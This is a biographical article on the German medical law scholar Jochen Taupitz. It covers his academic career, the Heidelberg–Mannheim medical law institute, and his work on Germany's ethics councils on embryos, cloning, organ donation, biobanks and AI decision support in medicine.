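# Jochen Taupitz: a career in German medical law and ethics advice

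## Legal training, the Mannheim chair and the medical law institute

Jochen Taupitz, born in Detmold in 1953, is a German scholar of private law who specialized in medical law. He held a chair (a full professorship with its own staff and defined subjects) at the University of Mannheim from 1990 until he retired in 2019. For almost twenty-four years he directed a medical law institute that Mannheim runs jointly with the University of Heidelberg. He also sat on Germany's national ethics councils from 2001 to 2016.

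### The route to a chair

Law students in Germany study at a university but take state examinations. After the first, they work for about two years as trainees in courts, public offices and law firms, and then sit the second, which qualifies them to become a judge or practise as a lawyer. For an academic career, a candidate writes a doctoral thesis and then, usually over several years as a professor's assistant, a much larger thesis for the Habilitation, the qualification for a professorship. The Habilitation brings a licence to teach named subjects but not a post, so the new lecturer has to wait for a university to issue a call, a formal offer of a professorship. The recipient can accept the call, refuse it or use it to negotiate better terms at their current university.

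According to the curriculum vitae (*Lebenslauf*) he signed in January 2026, Taupitz began his studies at Göttingen in the winter of 1973, spent three semesters in Freiburg, then returned to Göttingen and passed the first state examination on 12 December 1978. Two days later he was working on his doctoral thesis. He finished it at the end of July 1980 and the next day started his practical training in the district of the Celle Higher Regional Court. Göttingen awarded him the doctorate with its highest distinction in July 1981, and he passed the second state examination in November 1982.

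The thesis was about liability when a third party damages a power line, an old problem in German tort law unrelated to medicine. If an excavator driver cuts a utility's cable, the utility can claim for the repair, but a factory that loses a day's production may own nothing that was damaged. The Civil Code makes a careless person pay for harm to certain protected interests, such as health and property, which do not normally include purely financial loss. The factory's claim therefore depends largely on whether the power cut spoiled something it owned or only left its machines idle.

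One of the two examiners was Erwin Deutsch, a Göttingen professor who did much to establish medical law as a subject in Germany. Taupitz worked for Deutsch from October 1980, at first alongside his court training, then from January 1983 as a regular assistant. The two later edited books together on the control of medical research and on clinical trials. The Göttingen faculty accepted Taupitz's Habilitation on 12 December 1988, ten years to the day after his first state examination. Deutsch was again a reviewer, with Uwe Diederichsen and Christian Starck.

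Taupitz's licence to teach covered civil law, civil procedure, private international law (the rules that decide which country's law governs a cross-border case) and comparative law. After a year in a junior professorship at Göttingen, he moved on 1 February 1990 to a Mannheim chair in the same four subjects. Its title never included medical law. He turned down civil law chairs at Kiel in 1993 and Bonn in 1998, both of which came with a share in running an institute. Both offers were for general private law, although the public came to know him through the subjects of embryos and advance directives. In June 2003, after four weeks' thought, he declined the directorship of the Swiss Institute of Comparative Law in Lausanne. Heidelberg offered him a chair in civil law and medical law the following month, and he declined it in March 2004.

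From February 1996 to the end of 2002 he was also a part-time judge at the Higher Regional Court of Karlsruhe, which mainly hears appeals. He retired from the chair on 1 August 2019 but taught the same four subjects for another three years as an "active senior professor". Since August 2022 his title has been "senior professor".

### Professional codes, errors and leftover blood

Taupitz's Habilitation thesis dealt with the codes of conduct of the liberal professions, meaning physicians, lawyers, pharmacists and others who sell expert services on their own responsibility. The 1991 book edition runs to 1,640 pages, according to his list of publications. Its subtitle gives the topics as the codes' historical development, their functions and their place in the legal system.

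The legal status of professional codes was a disputed problem at the time. Professions such as medicine and law have chambers that write these codes, and members who break them can face professional discipline, much as if they had broken a law. But because the profession writes its own rules, a ban on advertising, for example, can protect established practices from competition as well as the public from quackery. The Federal Constitutional Court had intervened more than once. In 1972 it held that the legislature could not leave the core rules on who may practise as a specialist to the physicians' chambers alone. In July 1987, while Taupitz was still Deutsch's assistant, it ruled that the bar's guidelines on conduct could no longer be used to specify lawyers' statutory duties.

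That subject is closely related to medical law. A physician's code covers confidentiality, what to tell patients, and research on human beings, and whether a breach of the code also makes the physician liable in damages is a question of both private law and medical law. The *Jahresbericht 2019* (2020), the annual report of Taupitz's institute, the IMGB, still lists the law of the liberal professions, including professional liability, first among his research fields, with medical law after it.

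Two short books from the same years are closer to Taupitz's later work. In 1989 he published a 122-page book on whether private law obliges people to reveal their own misconduct without being asked. A patient who was under anaesthetic, for example, may never learn that the surgeon made a mistake, and cannot claim compensation for an injury that looks like bad luck. But there is also a strong reluctance to make people supply evidence against themselves. Taupitz took the question directly to physicians in a 1998 booklet, using its title to ask whether doctors' errors lie beneath a cloak of silence.

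The legislature addressed the question in 2013, when it wrote the treatment contract into the Civil Code. A physician who can see signs of a treatment error must tell the patient if the patient asks, and must do so unasked if this is necessary to avert a danger to health. Prosecutors may use that disclosure as evidence against the physician only with the physician's consent. Under this rule, a physician whom nobody asks may stay silent if no further harm threatens, even if the patient may have a claim for money.

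The other book, written with Michael Schröder and published in 1991, is *Menschliches Blut: verwendbar nach Belieben des Arztes?* ("Human blood: usable as the physician pleases?"). It concerns the uses that physicians may make of bodily substances without the knowledge of the person they came from. For example, a clinic with blood left over from a test might run a different test on it, use it for research, or sell it. The patient agreed to the blood draw, and the later uses don't involve touching the patient's body again, so the usual rule that treatment requires consent doesn't settle whether they are allowed. The remaining questions are who owns a substance once it has left the body, and how far a person's right to control his or her own personal sphere extends to it.

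Taupitz continued to work on the use of human bodily substances, which had seemed a minor matter of hospital routine in 1991 but became a practical problem for large medical research collections. He lists a 2016 article, with Daniel Strech and others, that offers a template for "broad consent", by which donors to a biobank (a store of samples for research) agree in advance to studies not yet designed. In 2017 he published an article on whether selling leftover blood to makers of medical devices requires the patient's consent. He also supervised Marie Schreiber's dissertation on research with bodily substances from minors, which won the institute's 2018 prize.

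### Patient autonomy before the lawyers' congress

The Deutscher Juristentag is a congress at which German judges, attorneys, officials and professors debate proposals for legal reform. It commissions an expert report for each section, discusses the report and votes on recommendations to the legislature. For the 63rd congress, in Leipzig in 2000, Taupitz wrote a 130-page report on whether Germany should adopt private-law rules to secure patients' autonomy at the end of life. Alongside it, he edited a 1,049-page bilingual documentation of other countries' private law on the same question.

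The question mattered because patients who can no longer speak depend on what they said earlier and on who speaks for them now. Criminal law can settle when a physician who stops treatment commits a crime, but it is poorly suited to deciding whether a document signed five years ago binds the physician, who should interpret it, and when a court must become involved. These questions concern declarations and representation, which are core subjects of private law.

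Nine years later the legislature answered yes to the question in the report's title, with an act that added rules on advance directives to the Civil Code from September 2009. An adult capable of consenting can state in writing which future examinations and treatments they accept or refuse. The patient's representative checks whether the directive fits the situation that has arisen and, if it does, must make sure others respect it. The patient can withdraw it at any time and in any form. When refusing treatment could lead to death, a court has to approve only if the physician and the representative disagree about what the patient wants.

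The fiercest dispute was over whether advance directives should bind only when an illness was irreversible and fatal, as some politicians wanted. A bill from the debate, *Gesetzentwurf Patientenverfuegung*, rejected any such limit on the ground that it would force sick people to undergo interventions against their will. The act of 2009 also set no such limit, so a directive applies whatever the kind or stage of the illness.

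It is unclear how much of this goes back to Leipzig. The legislature used private law, the instrument Taupitz had examined, for the purpose named in his report's title. But a great many people had worked on the question by 2009. The Federal Court of Justice had held in 2003 that directives bind a patient's representative, and the National Ethics Council, with Taupitz as a member, had published an opinion on them in 2005. The match between his report and a statute passed nine years later is therefore weak evidence of influence.

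### An institute of two universities

The Universities of Heidelberg and Mannheim founded their joint institute, the IMGB, in October 1998, with Taupitz as managing director. Its English name is the Institute for German, European and International Medical Law, Public Health Law and Bioethics. Its rooms are in a tower of Mannheim Palace. Professors from both universities form its directorate. In 2019 it had three from each, who together covered private, criminal, public, social and insurance law.

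The IMGB was meant to combine private, criminal and public law, which German legal scholarship treats as separate branches, because medical questions cut across them. Its directors give the example of health insurance. The contract between physician and patient belongs to private law, but about 90 per cent of the population has statutory insurance, so public insurance law does much to shape that contract. A specialist in only one of these two branches would miss part of the problem. The directors also describe the institute as the only one in Germany that joins two universities and all three branches of law.

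Besides doing research, the institute writes expert opinions, especially on draft legislation, trains young lawyers for work in ministries, hospitals, insurers and ethics committees, and keeps a specialist library of about 9,200 items. Three of its professors, including Taupitz, served as legal members of the committee that meets every two weeks to review research on human beings at Heidelberg's medical faculty. Public money covers the institute's basic costs. A supporters' association, founded in December 1999, adds to this funding from annual fees of 50 euros for individuals and 500 euros for organisations.

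The book series, published by Springer, had reached volume 49 by 2019. That volume is a dissertation on heritable genetic changes that Silvia Deuring wrote under Taupitz's supervision. Earlier volumes cover subjects from smoking by minors to medicine in prisons. Others came out of international comparisons that Taupitz edited, including an 833-page volume on whether the Council of Europe's convention on biomedicine could serve as a model for the world. The December 2019 conference, on compliance in hospitals, was more practical. A lawyer went through real corruption cases, and an economist asked whether too much compliance hurts a clinic's finances. In autumn 2019, Taupitz's students were writing seminar papers on liability for artificial intelligence in medicine, and he soon published on the subject himself.

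### CHIMBRIDS: mixtures of human and animal

The European Union funded the institute's most ambitious comparative project, which began on 1 October 2005 and ran for twenty-six months. Under Taupitz's direction, the IMGB coordinated more than 25 scientists, ethicists and lawyers from sixteen countries, who studied the creation of organisms that are part human and part animal. *CHIMBRIDS* (Taupitz and Weschka, 2009) presents the results in 1,039 pages.

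The project's name came from a problem of definition. A chimera, such as a mouse with human nerve cells in its brain, contains cells from distinct individuals. A hybrid comes from the egg of one species and the sperm of another, and all its cells have the same genome. A rabbit's egg whose nucleus has been replaced with that of a human body cell fits neither definition, because no sperm was involved and the result is not a mixture of cells from two creatures. A statute that forbids "hybrids" may or may not cover such a case, so the group coined "chimbrid" for everything of the kind.

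The partners started from ten cases rather than from principles, and took nearly all of them from published experiments. Besides the mouse brain and the rabbit egg, the cases included a newborn child who received a baboon's heart, pig cells in the brains of patients with Parkinson's disease, a goat whose milk contained a human protein, and the old fertility test of whether a man's sperm can penetrate a hamster's egg. For each case, a scientist explained the procedure, an ethicist set out how different moral theories would judge it, and lawyers reported how their own countries' law would treat it. The lawyers' reports were then used in a comparison.

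*The Chimbrids project*, the IMGB's summary of the comparison, reports that no binding international treaty or EU legislation dealt explicitly with such mixtures. Only France and Switzerland appeared to have statutes on transplants from animals to humans. Germany, Canada, Japan, Spain, Switzerland and the United Kingdom had legislation on at least some mixtures made with eggs or sperm, but the group found no explicit rules of that sort in Austria, France, Sweden, Israel or the United States. None of the participating countries legally defined where "animal" ends and "human" begins, although all of them treat the two under different laws.

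The group sorted the ethical positions by their criterion for moral status. If the criterion is the capacity for pleasure and pain, an early embryo of any species has no claim to protection. If it is self-consciousness and reason, the embryo's claim depends on whether the mere potential to develop them counts, and often nobody can tell whether a mixed embryo has that potential. If it is membership of the human species, an experimenter must first know which species the embryo belongs to, and the experiment has made that unclear.

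The partners tried not to impose an ethical view of their own on legislators, but did not entirely succeed. The IMGB summary calls the appeal to species membership "difficult to defend", and its recommendations presuppose that every experiment with human embryos requires a justification. This is a respectable middle position, but it excludes both the view that no justification could ever suffice and the view that experiments on early embryos need none.

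The group's requests to governments were milder. Taupitz and Weschka (2009), in *Recommendations*, urge that such research go ahead only after careful consideration of its scientific merit, the ethics of human and animal research, the law, and the effects on society and the environment. They recommend that states open a public debate, check whether their existing rules suffice and only then decide whether they need new ones, and that the Council of Europe and the European Union consider what falls within their own powers. The recommendations mostly list steps to take and give little guidance on what to permit. A legislator deciding whether to allow the rabbit egg would have found more help in the ten cases, which set out the laws of a dozen countries for comparison. Taupitz was a member of the German Ethics Council when it issued an opinion on human–animal mixtures in 2011.

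Later projects at the institute also brought scientists, ethicists and lawyers together on one problem. From 2016 to 2019 Taupitz coordinated a study of genome editing in humans for the federal research ministry, and from 2016 he led the legal and ethical part of a project on interactive micro-implants, meant for example to suppress tinnitus or restore a hand's grip. By 2019 colleagues led the institute's other three externally funded projects. He stayed on as managing director until 8 September 2022, some five weeks after his active senior professorship ended. The University of Mannheim's *Prof. Dr. Jochen Taupitz* page still describes him as the institute's director, but according to his curriculum vitae he no longer holds that post.

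## Service on the national ethics councils, 2001 to 2016

While building up the institute in Mannheim, Taupitz also sat on the two bodies that advised German politicians on bioethics, the second of which replaced the first.

### Two councils, three ways to a seat

In May 2001 Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's cabinet decided to create a National Ethics Council of up to 25 people and to choose them without parliament's involvement. Parliament already had its own advisory body, a study commission of deputies and outside experts on law and ethics in modern medicine. The Berlin weekly Jungle World complained that the new council lacked any democratic legitimacy and that its recommendations always favoured research.

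The Ethics Council Act of 2007 addressed the first complaint. The 2012 leaflet *Der Deutsche Ethikrat stellt sich vor* ("The German Ethics Council introduces itself") gives the rules for the successor body, the German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat), which has 26 members. The federal parliament, the Bundestag, proposes half of them and the government the other half. The president of the Bundestag appoints them for four years, and they can be reappointed once. Members may not belong to a federal or state parliament or government. Parliament's role is more than a formality. In June 2024 the Bundestag confirmed only 12 of 13 candidates and one seat stayed empty, according to the leaflet's 2024 edition.

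According to his curriculum vitae, the cabinet appointed Taupitz to the first council in 2001 and again in 2005, and he served until it dissolved in 2008. The Bundestag then elected him to the second council. In 2012 the government proposed him for a seat in its half of the council, and his fellow members made him one of three deputies to the new chair, the medical ethicist Christiane Woopen. His support did not depend on one party, since a government of Social Democrats and Greens first appointed him and one of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats proposed him in 2012. He reached the limit of two terms in April 2016, so his years on the first council evidently did not count towards it.

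### From working group to vote

The German Ethics Council can issue opinions on its own initiative or at the request of parliament or the government. A group of members hears experts and prepares a draft, which the full council debates at its monthly meetings. Where members cannot agree, the council publishes the rival positions and their reasons in the opinion, and the 2007 act gives dissenters the right to state their view there. Its opinions are not binding. Only parliament can make statutes, and the council cannot approve or stop research projects.

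Both councils took votes, which some critics thought was the wrong way to do ethics. IMABE, a bioethics institute in Vienna, objected that the first council had put irreconcilable views to a simple majority vote. An argument about embryos is no better because fifteen people hold it rather than ten, but parliament can see from the count how far informed people disagree, which a text that smoothed over the split would hide.

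Taupitz lists contributions to 12 opinions of the first council and 13 of the second. Their subjects include the anonymous abandonment of newborn babies and the ban on incest. His own position has to be taken from what he signed or published himself, because he may have contributed to an opinion without agreeing with all of it.

### Importing embryonic stem cells

Researchers obtain embryonic stem cells by destroying an embryo a few days old, which the Embryo Protection Act forbids in Germany. The cells can develop into many tissues but, as far as scientists knew, not into a human being, so they did not count as embryos and no statute banned importing them. In 2001 the German Research Foundation, the main public funder of research, was about to decide on a project with imported cells. The National Ethics Council took up the question at its first meeting and asked the foundation to wait until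 early December. The council voted on 29 November, and a press release, Universität Bonn's *Bonner Stammzellforscher Oliver Brüstle* (2001), welcomed the result the same day.

The Nationaler Ethikrat's *Zum Import menschlicher embryonaler Stammzellen* (2001) sets out both sides of the debate. Supporters of the research argued that the constitution protects human dignity and life but leaves open when that protection starts, and that the Federal Constitutional Court's abortion rulings concern only the time after an embryo has implanted in the womb. Because an embryo can still split into twins until about the fourteenth day, they considered it human life but not yet a human individual before then. They also argued that a strict research ban would be inconsistent with existing law, because it would protect an embryo in a dish more than a more developed one in the womb. German law allows the coil,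 which can prevent an embryo from implanting, and in practice lets a woman who has had counselling end a pregnancy in the first three months.

Opponents replied that fertilization is the only real leap in development, which is continuous afterwards. They argued that if one embryo can become two people, that is a reason to protect it more. They also argued that protection by degrees does not help an embryo, because it cannot give up part of its life and keep the rest. Finally, they feared that if the right to life depends on consciousness or reason, people already born who lack them could lose that right.

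On the further question of import, someone who thought it wrong to destroy embryos might still accept cells from embryos already destroyed abroad, provided that German demand caused no further destruction. Opponents thought it inconsistent to protect embryos strictly at home and then use what researchers elsewhere had gained by destroying them. Supporters answered that consistency would also require Germany to refuse any therapy that later came out of the research, and nobody expected it to do that.

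Fifteen members voted to allow import under strict conditions, at first for three years. The cells had to come from embryos left over from fertility treatment, the couple had to have agreed without payment, and an ethics committee had to approve each project. Nine of the fifteen would also have accepted deriving such cells in Germany. Ten members wanted a moratorium while parliament clarified a list of open points by the end of 2004, and four of those ten rejected import on principle. The opinion gives only vote totals, so it does not show how Taupitz voted.

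The Ärztekammer Nordrhein, a regional chamber of physicians, reported at the time that the disagreement cut across political camps. Parliament debated the matter on 30 January 2002, and the Bundestag's record lists a motion against any import on the agenda. A compromise won, and the Stem Cell Act of June 2002 forbids import in principle but permits it for research under conditions that largely match the majority's list. Other bodies had proposed similar conditions, so it is hard to tell how much the council influenced the law.

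Parliament clearly departed from the fifteen's advice on one point. They had opposed any cutoff date, but the act admitted only cells that laboratories had obtained before 1 January 2002, so that German demand could not cause the destruction of further embryos. The fifteen thought German demand was too small to matter. They also expected foreign laboratories to develop better cell lines, such as ones cultured without animal substances, which researchers in Germany would then be unable to use.

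In the Nationaler Ethikrat's *Zur Frage einer Änderung des Stammzellgesetzes* (2007), a majority favoured replacing the fixed date with case-by-case review. In April 2008, parliament kept a fixed date but moved it to 1 May 2007. Taupitz gave evidence as an individual expert at parliamentary hearings on the subject in May 2007 and March 2008.

### Cloning

To clone a human being, a scientist would replace the nucleus of an egg with that of a body cell. If the scientist placed the resulting embryo in a womb, the child would be a genetic twin of the person who supplied the cell. If the scientist instead took stem cells from the embryo after a few days, those cells would match that person's tissue. The Embryo Protection Act of 1990 banned cloning, but lawyers disputed whether its wording covered this technique.

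In September 2004, the Nationaler Ethikrat unanimously supported a worldwide ban on cloning children, and not only because the technique was still dangerous. Its members agreed much less about the reasons. Some thought cloning would violate the child's dignity because other people would have deliberately determined its genes. Others objected that nobody exists yet whose dignity the act could violate, and that no child chooses its genes. They also answered the charge that a clone would be a means to someone else's ends by pointing out that some parents conceive a child in the ordinary way to save a relationship or to have an heir for the family firm. One argument avoided most of these disputes by holding that, even if cloning could become safe, scientists could make it so only by experimenting on human beings.

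The council split three ways over cloning for research. Supporters of Position A wanted to give the cloned embryo full protection from the start, with an explicit criminal ban that would also cover Germans who took part abroad. Supporters of Position C rejected research cloning given the state of the science at the time. According to the journalist Ulrike Baureithel, 12 of the 25 members signed Position B, which would have permitted research cloning under regulation. They held that the constitution protects such early embryos less strongly, so the freedom of research can outweigh that protection. Baureithel found it revealing that they now wrote "blastocysts", the biological name for that stage, instead of "embryos".

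Despite the split, the council jointly advised against allowing research cloning in Germany for the time being, which does not fit the accusation that it always sided with research.

Taupitz had published two articles in 2001, one on the law of therapeutic cloning and one on the Embryo Protection Act with "graded human dignity" in its title. Position B is based on the idea of graded protection, so the title is some evidence that he leaned toward it, though weaker than his signature would be.

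Parliament left the ban as it was. The debate also became somewhat less urgent when a South Korean team, whose reported success had stirred it up in 2004, was found to have fabricated its data. Other researchers obtained human stem cells by this method in 2013. The health ministers of the German states then prompted the second council, the Deutscher Ethikrat, to return to the problem in *Stammzellforschung* (2014), when Taupitz was a deputy chair. By then lawyers were also arguing about whether German statutes covered eggs and sperm made from stem cells.

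### Testing embryos before pregnancy

In preimplantation genetic diagnosis, a laboratory tests embryos from artificial fertilization for a hereditary disease before a physician transfers one to the womb. German physicians had long assumed that the Embryo Protection Act forbade this. A Berlin gynaecologist used the procedure anyway and reported himself. In July 2010 the Federal Court of Justice confirmed his acquittal, and parliament then had to decide whether to limit the practice or ban it.

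When the German Ethics Council published its opinion on preimplantation genetic diagnosis in March 2011, 13 members favoured limited permission and 11 a ban. Supporters of permission relied largely on existing law, which already allowed a couple with a high risk of passing on a severe disease to begin a pregnancy, have the fetus tested and then end the pregnancy. They argued that this was harder on the woman than testing embryos before implantation and destroyed a more developed being. Opponents rejected the comparison because a pregnant woman faces a conflict involving her own body, whereas in the laboratory people create several embryos knowing that they will discard some. They also doubted that the test would remain confined to a few severe diseases, and feared how selection would affect disabled people's sense of their place in society.

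Shortly before the council's opinion, Taupitz had helped to write a statement for the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, that supported allowing preimplantation genetic diagnosis within limits. Parliament also chose limited permission in July 2011. The new section 3a of the Embryo Protection Act allows the test if there is a high risk of a serious hereditary disease, or if severe damage to the embryo would probably lead to a stillbirth or miscarriage. An ethics committee must approve each case.

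Taupitz continued to examine the compromise as a lawyer after parliament adopted it. He wrote the commentary on section 3a for the 2014 edition of a handbook on the act. In a 2015 article with Benjamin Hermes, he asked whether the new rules had missed the reality of medical practice.

### Brain death and organ donation

Under the Transplantation Act of 1997, physicians may remove organs from a dead donor only after establishing both that the donor has died and that the whole brain has irreversibly stopped working. The act does not expressly equate the two conditions, which leaves room to ask whether a person whose brain has failed but whose heart still beats on a ventilator is dead.

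In its opinion of February 2015, the council was divided over whether a brain-dead person is dead. A majority held that brain death is a reliable sign of death, because without a brain the body no longer functions as a whole organism and interacts with its surroundings. The minority pointed out that such a body, with intensive care, can still heal wounds and even sustain a pregnancy, and concluded that the person is still alive. The minority also accepted organ removal after brain death if the donor had consented, which meant giving up the rule that donors of vital organs must be dead. The dispute therefore mattered more for what physicians may honestly tell relatives than for whether transplants could continue.

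During most of his term as deputy chair, Taupitz also served on the German Medical Association's working group revising the guidelines physicians use to establish brain death. Two later groups he sat on had "a sure sign of death" in their titles, which matches the view of the council majority. The titles suggest that he shared this view but do not prove it.

Parliament has left the criterion unchanged. It also did not follow the first council's 2007 advice on finding more donors, which was to ask everybody to declare a decision and, if someone stayed silent, to allow organ removal unless the relatives objected. Taupitz presented the plan in his own articles, describing it in one as a remedy for the consequences of inertia. In 2020 parliament voted down a bill that would have treated silence as consent.

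### Biobanks and the price of broad consent

In an opinion of March 2004, the first council proposed allowing biobank donors to give broad consent, even though they cannot know exactly which studies they are agreeing to. The opinion came with a joint declaration by the German council and its French counterpart, according to *Nationaler Ethikrat (Archiv)*, an archive kept by DRZE, a German bioethics documentation centre.

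In 2010 the German Ethics Council went further and proposed a five-part legal scheme. The most important part was biobank secrecy, a duty not to pass personal data to anyone outside research, including insurers, employers and the police. The council also wanted binding limits on the use of samples, review by ethics committees, quality controls and public information about what each biobank does. Together, these rules would give donors statutory protection in exchange for giving up control over individual studies.

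Taupitz explained both opinions to other lawyers and researchers. He published English accounts of the first in 2006 and 2009, and in 2012 he and Jukka Weigel wrote a 47-page article on the second council's scheme. The title of another article they published that year refers to the "necessity" of broad consent and of complementary rules to protect personal data. This is the clearest case in which he defended a council's central idea under his own name. Researchers adopted broad consent, and he later helped write a template for it. But parliament never passed a biobank act, so the part of the scheme that required a statute is still missing.

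### A lawyer on an ethics council

When the Deutscher Ethikrat introduced its members in 2012, Taupitz wrote that as a legal scholar he felt bound above all by the constitution and its core, the free democratic order. He also tried to help avoid inconsistencies in the law and ensure that the council properly considered experience in other legal systems. He named no moral principle beyond the constitution, whereas the Catholic theologian Eberhard Schockenhoff named human dignity and the protection of life as his guiding priorities.

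The interest in foreign law is familiar from his comparative projects in Mannheim. Members repeatedly appealed to consistency in the debates on embryos, but consistency does not determine which way the law should change. If an embryo has more protection in a dish than in the womb, parliament can remove the mismatch by relaxing one rule or tightening the other, and choosing between them requires a moral judgment.

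In 2003 Taupitz published a seven-page article in the law journal *JuristenZeitung* asking whether ethics is neglected in political ethics commissions. There are at least two risks. Politicians may pick members who will justify a decision already taken, and members may argue about what the constitution permits instead of what is right. The printed dissents offer some protection against the first risk, since no government can present a vote of 15 to 10 as a settled ethical judgment. They offer less protection against the second. In the stem cell opinion, much of the argument on both sides is constitutional interpretation.

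His second term ended in April 2016, soon after the council published opinions on embryo donation and the welfare of hospital patients. The council published its opinions on big data in health (2017) and artificial intelligence (2023) after he left.

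## The medical profession's ethics commission and his work on AI in medicine

When Taupitz's second term on the German Ethics Council ended in April 2016, he was also deputy chair of the Central Ethics Commission (Zentrale Ethikkommission, ZEKO), which physicians had set up themselves. He became its chair that November. The commission is based at the German Medical Association, the national body of the chambers of physicians. According to his curriculum vitae, he joined it in March 1995, became deputy chair in 2004 and chaired it until 2022. Members serve three-year terms, with no limit on the number of terms. In *25 Jahre Zentrale Ethikkommission* (2022), Taupitz counted 60 members since the commission began, of whom only he had served in all nine terms.

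### A commission of the physicians' own

The German Medical Association began discussing a national ethics commission in 1993, when several other European countries had one and Germany did not. Its leaders saw it partly as a way for physicians to forestall plans by the state and show that they led opinion in the field. The commission first met in July 1995, almost six years before the cabinet created the National Ethics Council.

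Despite these origins, ZEKO has a good deal of independence. It chooses its own subjects and publishes its opinions without the approval of the Association's board. The statute assigns 12 of up to 16 seats by discipline, with five for medicine, two for law and the rest for philosophy or theology and the natural and social sciences. Research organizations, churches and Jewish and Muslim bodies propose candidates, but the board appoints the members and the Association pays the costs. Until 2012 the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the German states, could each send two members, which would have loosened the commission's tie to the profession. Neither ever did, and the board abolished the right.

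ZEKO deals with general questions. It does not approve individual studies, unlike the committee at Heidelberg's medical faculty. A local ethics committee may ask it for a further opinion on a question of principle, but none had done so by the time Taupitz wrote. Working groups prepare ZEKO's opinions and the full commission debates them, usually several times. It had published 26 opinions by October 2021, including six on research involving people who cannot consent or on the treatment of such people.

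In the same article, Taupitz asked whether such commissions are only a fig leaf for politicians, who hand them decisions they would rather not answer for. His answer for ZEKO was a clear no. He described its work as sorting out complicated questions, setting out possible solutions with their consequences, and offering help to physicians and legislators without writing their rules for them. He conceded that such commissions, including ZEKO, can rarely prove that they caused a political decision, but noted that scholars cite ZEKO's opinions. He chaired the commission and was speaking at its anniversary, so his verdict that it had been a success is weak evidence. His concession about its influence is more credible, because he had no reason to exaggerate it.

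### Advice from software

On 23 June 2021 the Zentrale Ethikkommission bei der Bundesärztekammer unanimously adopted *Entscheidungsunterstützung ärztlicher Tätigkeit durch Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021), a statement on AI that helps physicians make decisions. Taupitz signed the preface as chair, and the Bonn philosopher Dirk Lanzerath led the drafting. The commission relied in the legal chapter on articles Taupitz had published in 2011 and 2021, so the statement also reflects his own view on some points.

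The statement covers clinical decision support systems, which give physicians information or recommendations on diagnosis, treatment or prognosis. Some of these systems follow rules written by a programmer, but ZEKO was mainly concerned with those that learn patterns from large numbers of past cases. The statement leaves out software for nurses and physiotherapists, symptom checkers and health apps that patients use on their own, and systems that do not support decisions, such as care robots.

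A footnote on the first page contains the premise for much of the rest of the paper. The commission wrote that only persons can decide or act, because humans and AI are categorically different. It said software can simulate single intelligent operations but lacks consciousness and does not understand language. ZEKO asserted this more than it argued for it. The footnote also fits poorly with the sentence it is attached to, which adopts a European expert group's definition of AI as systems that "act" in the physical or digital world. Software has become far better at language since 2021 and now carries out long tasks with little supervision, so the appeal to language is weaker than it was. In practice, the premise settles who is responsible, because if software cannot decide, the decision must always have been a physician's.

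The commission's evidence on accuracy was mixed, and it describes the technology of 2021. In one study, a neural network judged photographs of skin lesions better than dermatologists did, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. But ZEKO also cited a review in *The Lancet Digital Health* that started from more than 20,000 studies of image diagnosis, of which only a tiny fraction had checked their results on data from elsewhere. Such checks matter because a system trained on one hospital's scans may do worse with another hospital's machines and patients. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had drawn criticism for unsafe and incorrect advice. ZEKO added that agreement between software and physicians on a treatment proves little, since both can be wrong. Researchers would have to compare how the patients fared, which they seldom did.

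Biased data can produce errors that are hard to notice. If the training data contain few people with dark skin, a program may overlook their skin cancer more often while its average score stays high. A prognosis can also be self-fulfilling. If software predicts that a cancer patient will soon die, and the physicians switch from trying to cure the disease to relieving its symptoms, the patient's death then seems to confirm the prediction.

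The commission distinguished a device that its user does not understand from one that even its developers cannot follow. Physicians have always worked with devices they did not fully understand, so ZEKO doubted whether every physician needs an explanation of the algorithm. It instead required a plausibility check, which should be more careful the less transparent the system is. This rule is sensible for crude mistakes but less convincing where the software detects more than the physician does, because a physician who overrules it may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. ZEKO also recognized that physicians who use such systems every day may never acquire the experience they need to supervise them.

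According to the statement, physicians always remain responsible for diagnosis and treatment, but they should not carry the whole burden of introducing the technology. Hospitals have to choose suitable systems and train their staff. Legislators have to keep the rules up to date, and medical societies should cover the software in their guidelines so that standards do not differ from place to place.

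Ziethmann, Elia and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems at the Intersection of Technology and Ethics*, examined these duties one by one and found that several were assigned to nobody. For example, ZEKO wrote that someone must maintain the systems and protect them against hackers, but didn't say who. They also objected that "manufacturer" is too broad a term for the many people who collect the data, train the model and build the application around it. The criticism is fair for an ethical guideline, since a duty assigned to nobody in particular is easy to neglect. Their request for more detail on what physicians must understand about the algorithm is less persuasive, because they cite a study of a sepsis warning system in which physicians' trust came mostly from colleagues and their own experience, and knowledge of the model's inner workings mattered less.

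What physicians must tell patients about the software depends on how they use it. If it only assists with a treatment, ZEKO thought physicians probably need not mention it, although no court had settled the point. If it is a method of examination or treatment in its own right and is already standard, the ordinary rules on informed consent apply. While such a method is still new, the physician must explain that its benefit is not statistically proven and that it may have unknown risks, including bias and opacity. The patient then chooses between it and the standard method. One of the commission's examples of a method in its own right was an interactive implant for tinnitus, which Taupitz knew from the research project in Mannheim.

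Ziethmann and colleagues found this distinction confusing, because decision support should by definition only support. ZEKO's own recommendations forbid moving from assistance to automated decisions, yet its legal chapter explains when software that replaces a physician's decision needs the patient's explicit consent. A lawyer could answer that the law has to deal with what people actually do, even when they shouldn't do it. The commission would have been clearer if it had explained this.

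ZEKO's recommendations included controlled clinical trials before hospitals introduce a system widely, and training data that represent all groups of the population. It reminded physicians that they must report dangerous malfunctions to the federal authority for medical devices. Its statement that no special legal framework existed for such software is now out of date. The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains rules on training data and human oversight for high-risk systems, including many medical devices, and these rules take effect in stages. The profession's basic position has changed less. The German Medical Association made AI a main theme of its congress in Leipzig in May 2025 and again held that AI should support physicians' decisions and not replace them.

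### Who pays for a missed tumour

Taupitz had begun to write about the liability questions ten years before the statement, in a 2011 article on medical information technology, treatment according to guidelines and the physician's liability. Christian Katzenmeier, a professor of medical law in Cologne, cites the article in *Haftungsrechtliche Rahmenbedingungen der Digitalisierung des Gesundheitswesens* (2024) for the idea that a physician may have to justify *not* using an available AI system if it is safer than a human being. ZEKO took up the same idea from Taupitz, saying that a physician who does without a system may breach a duty of care once good evidence shows that the system is superior, although the cost of buying it also counts. The 2011 article also discussed software that steers physicians towards one drug company's products, as Katzenmeier notes in his chapter of Grundmann, Hey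 and colleagues (2023), *Die Macht der Algorithmen*.

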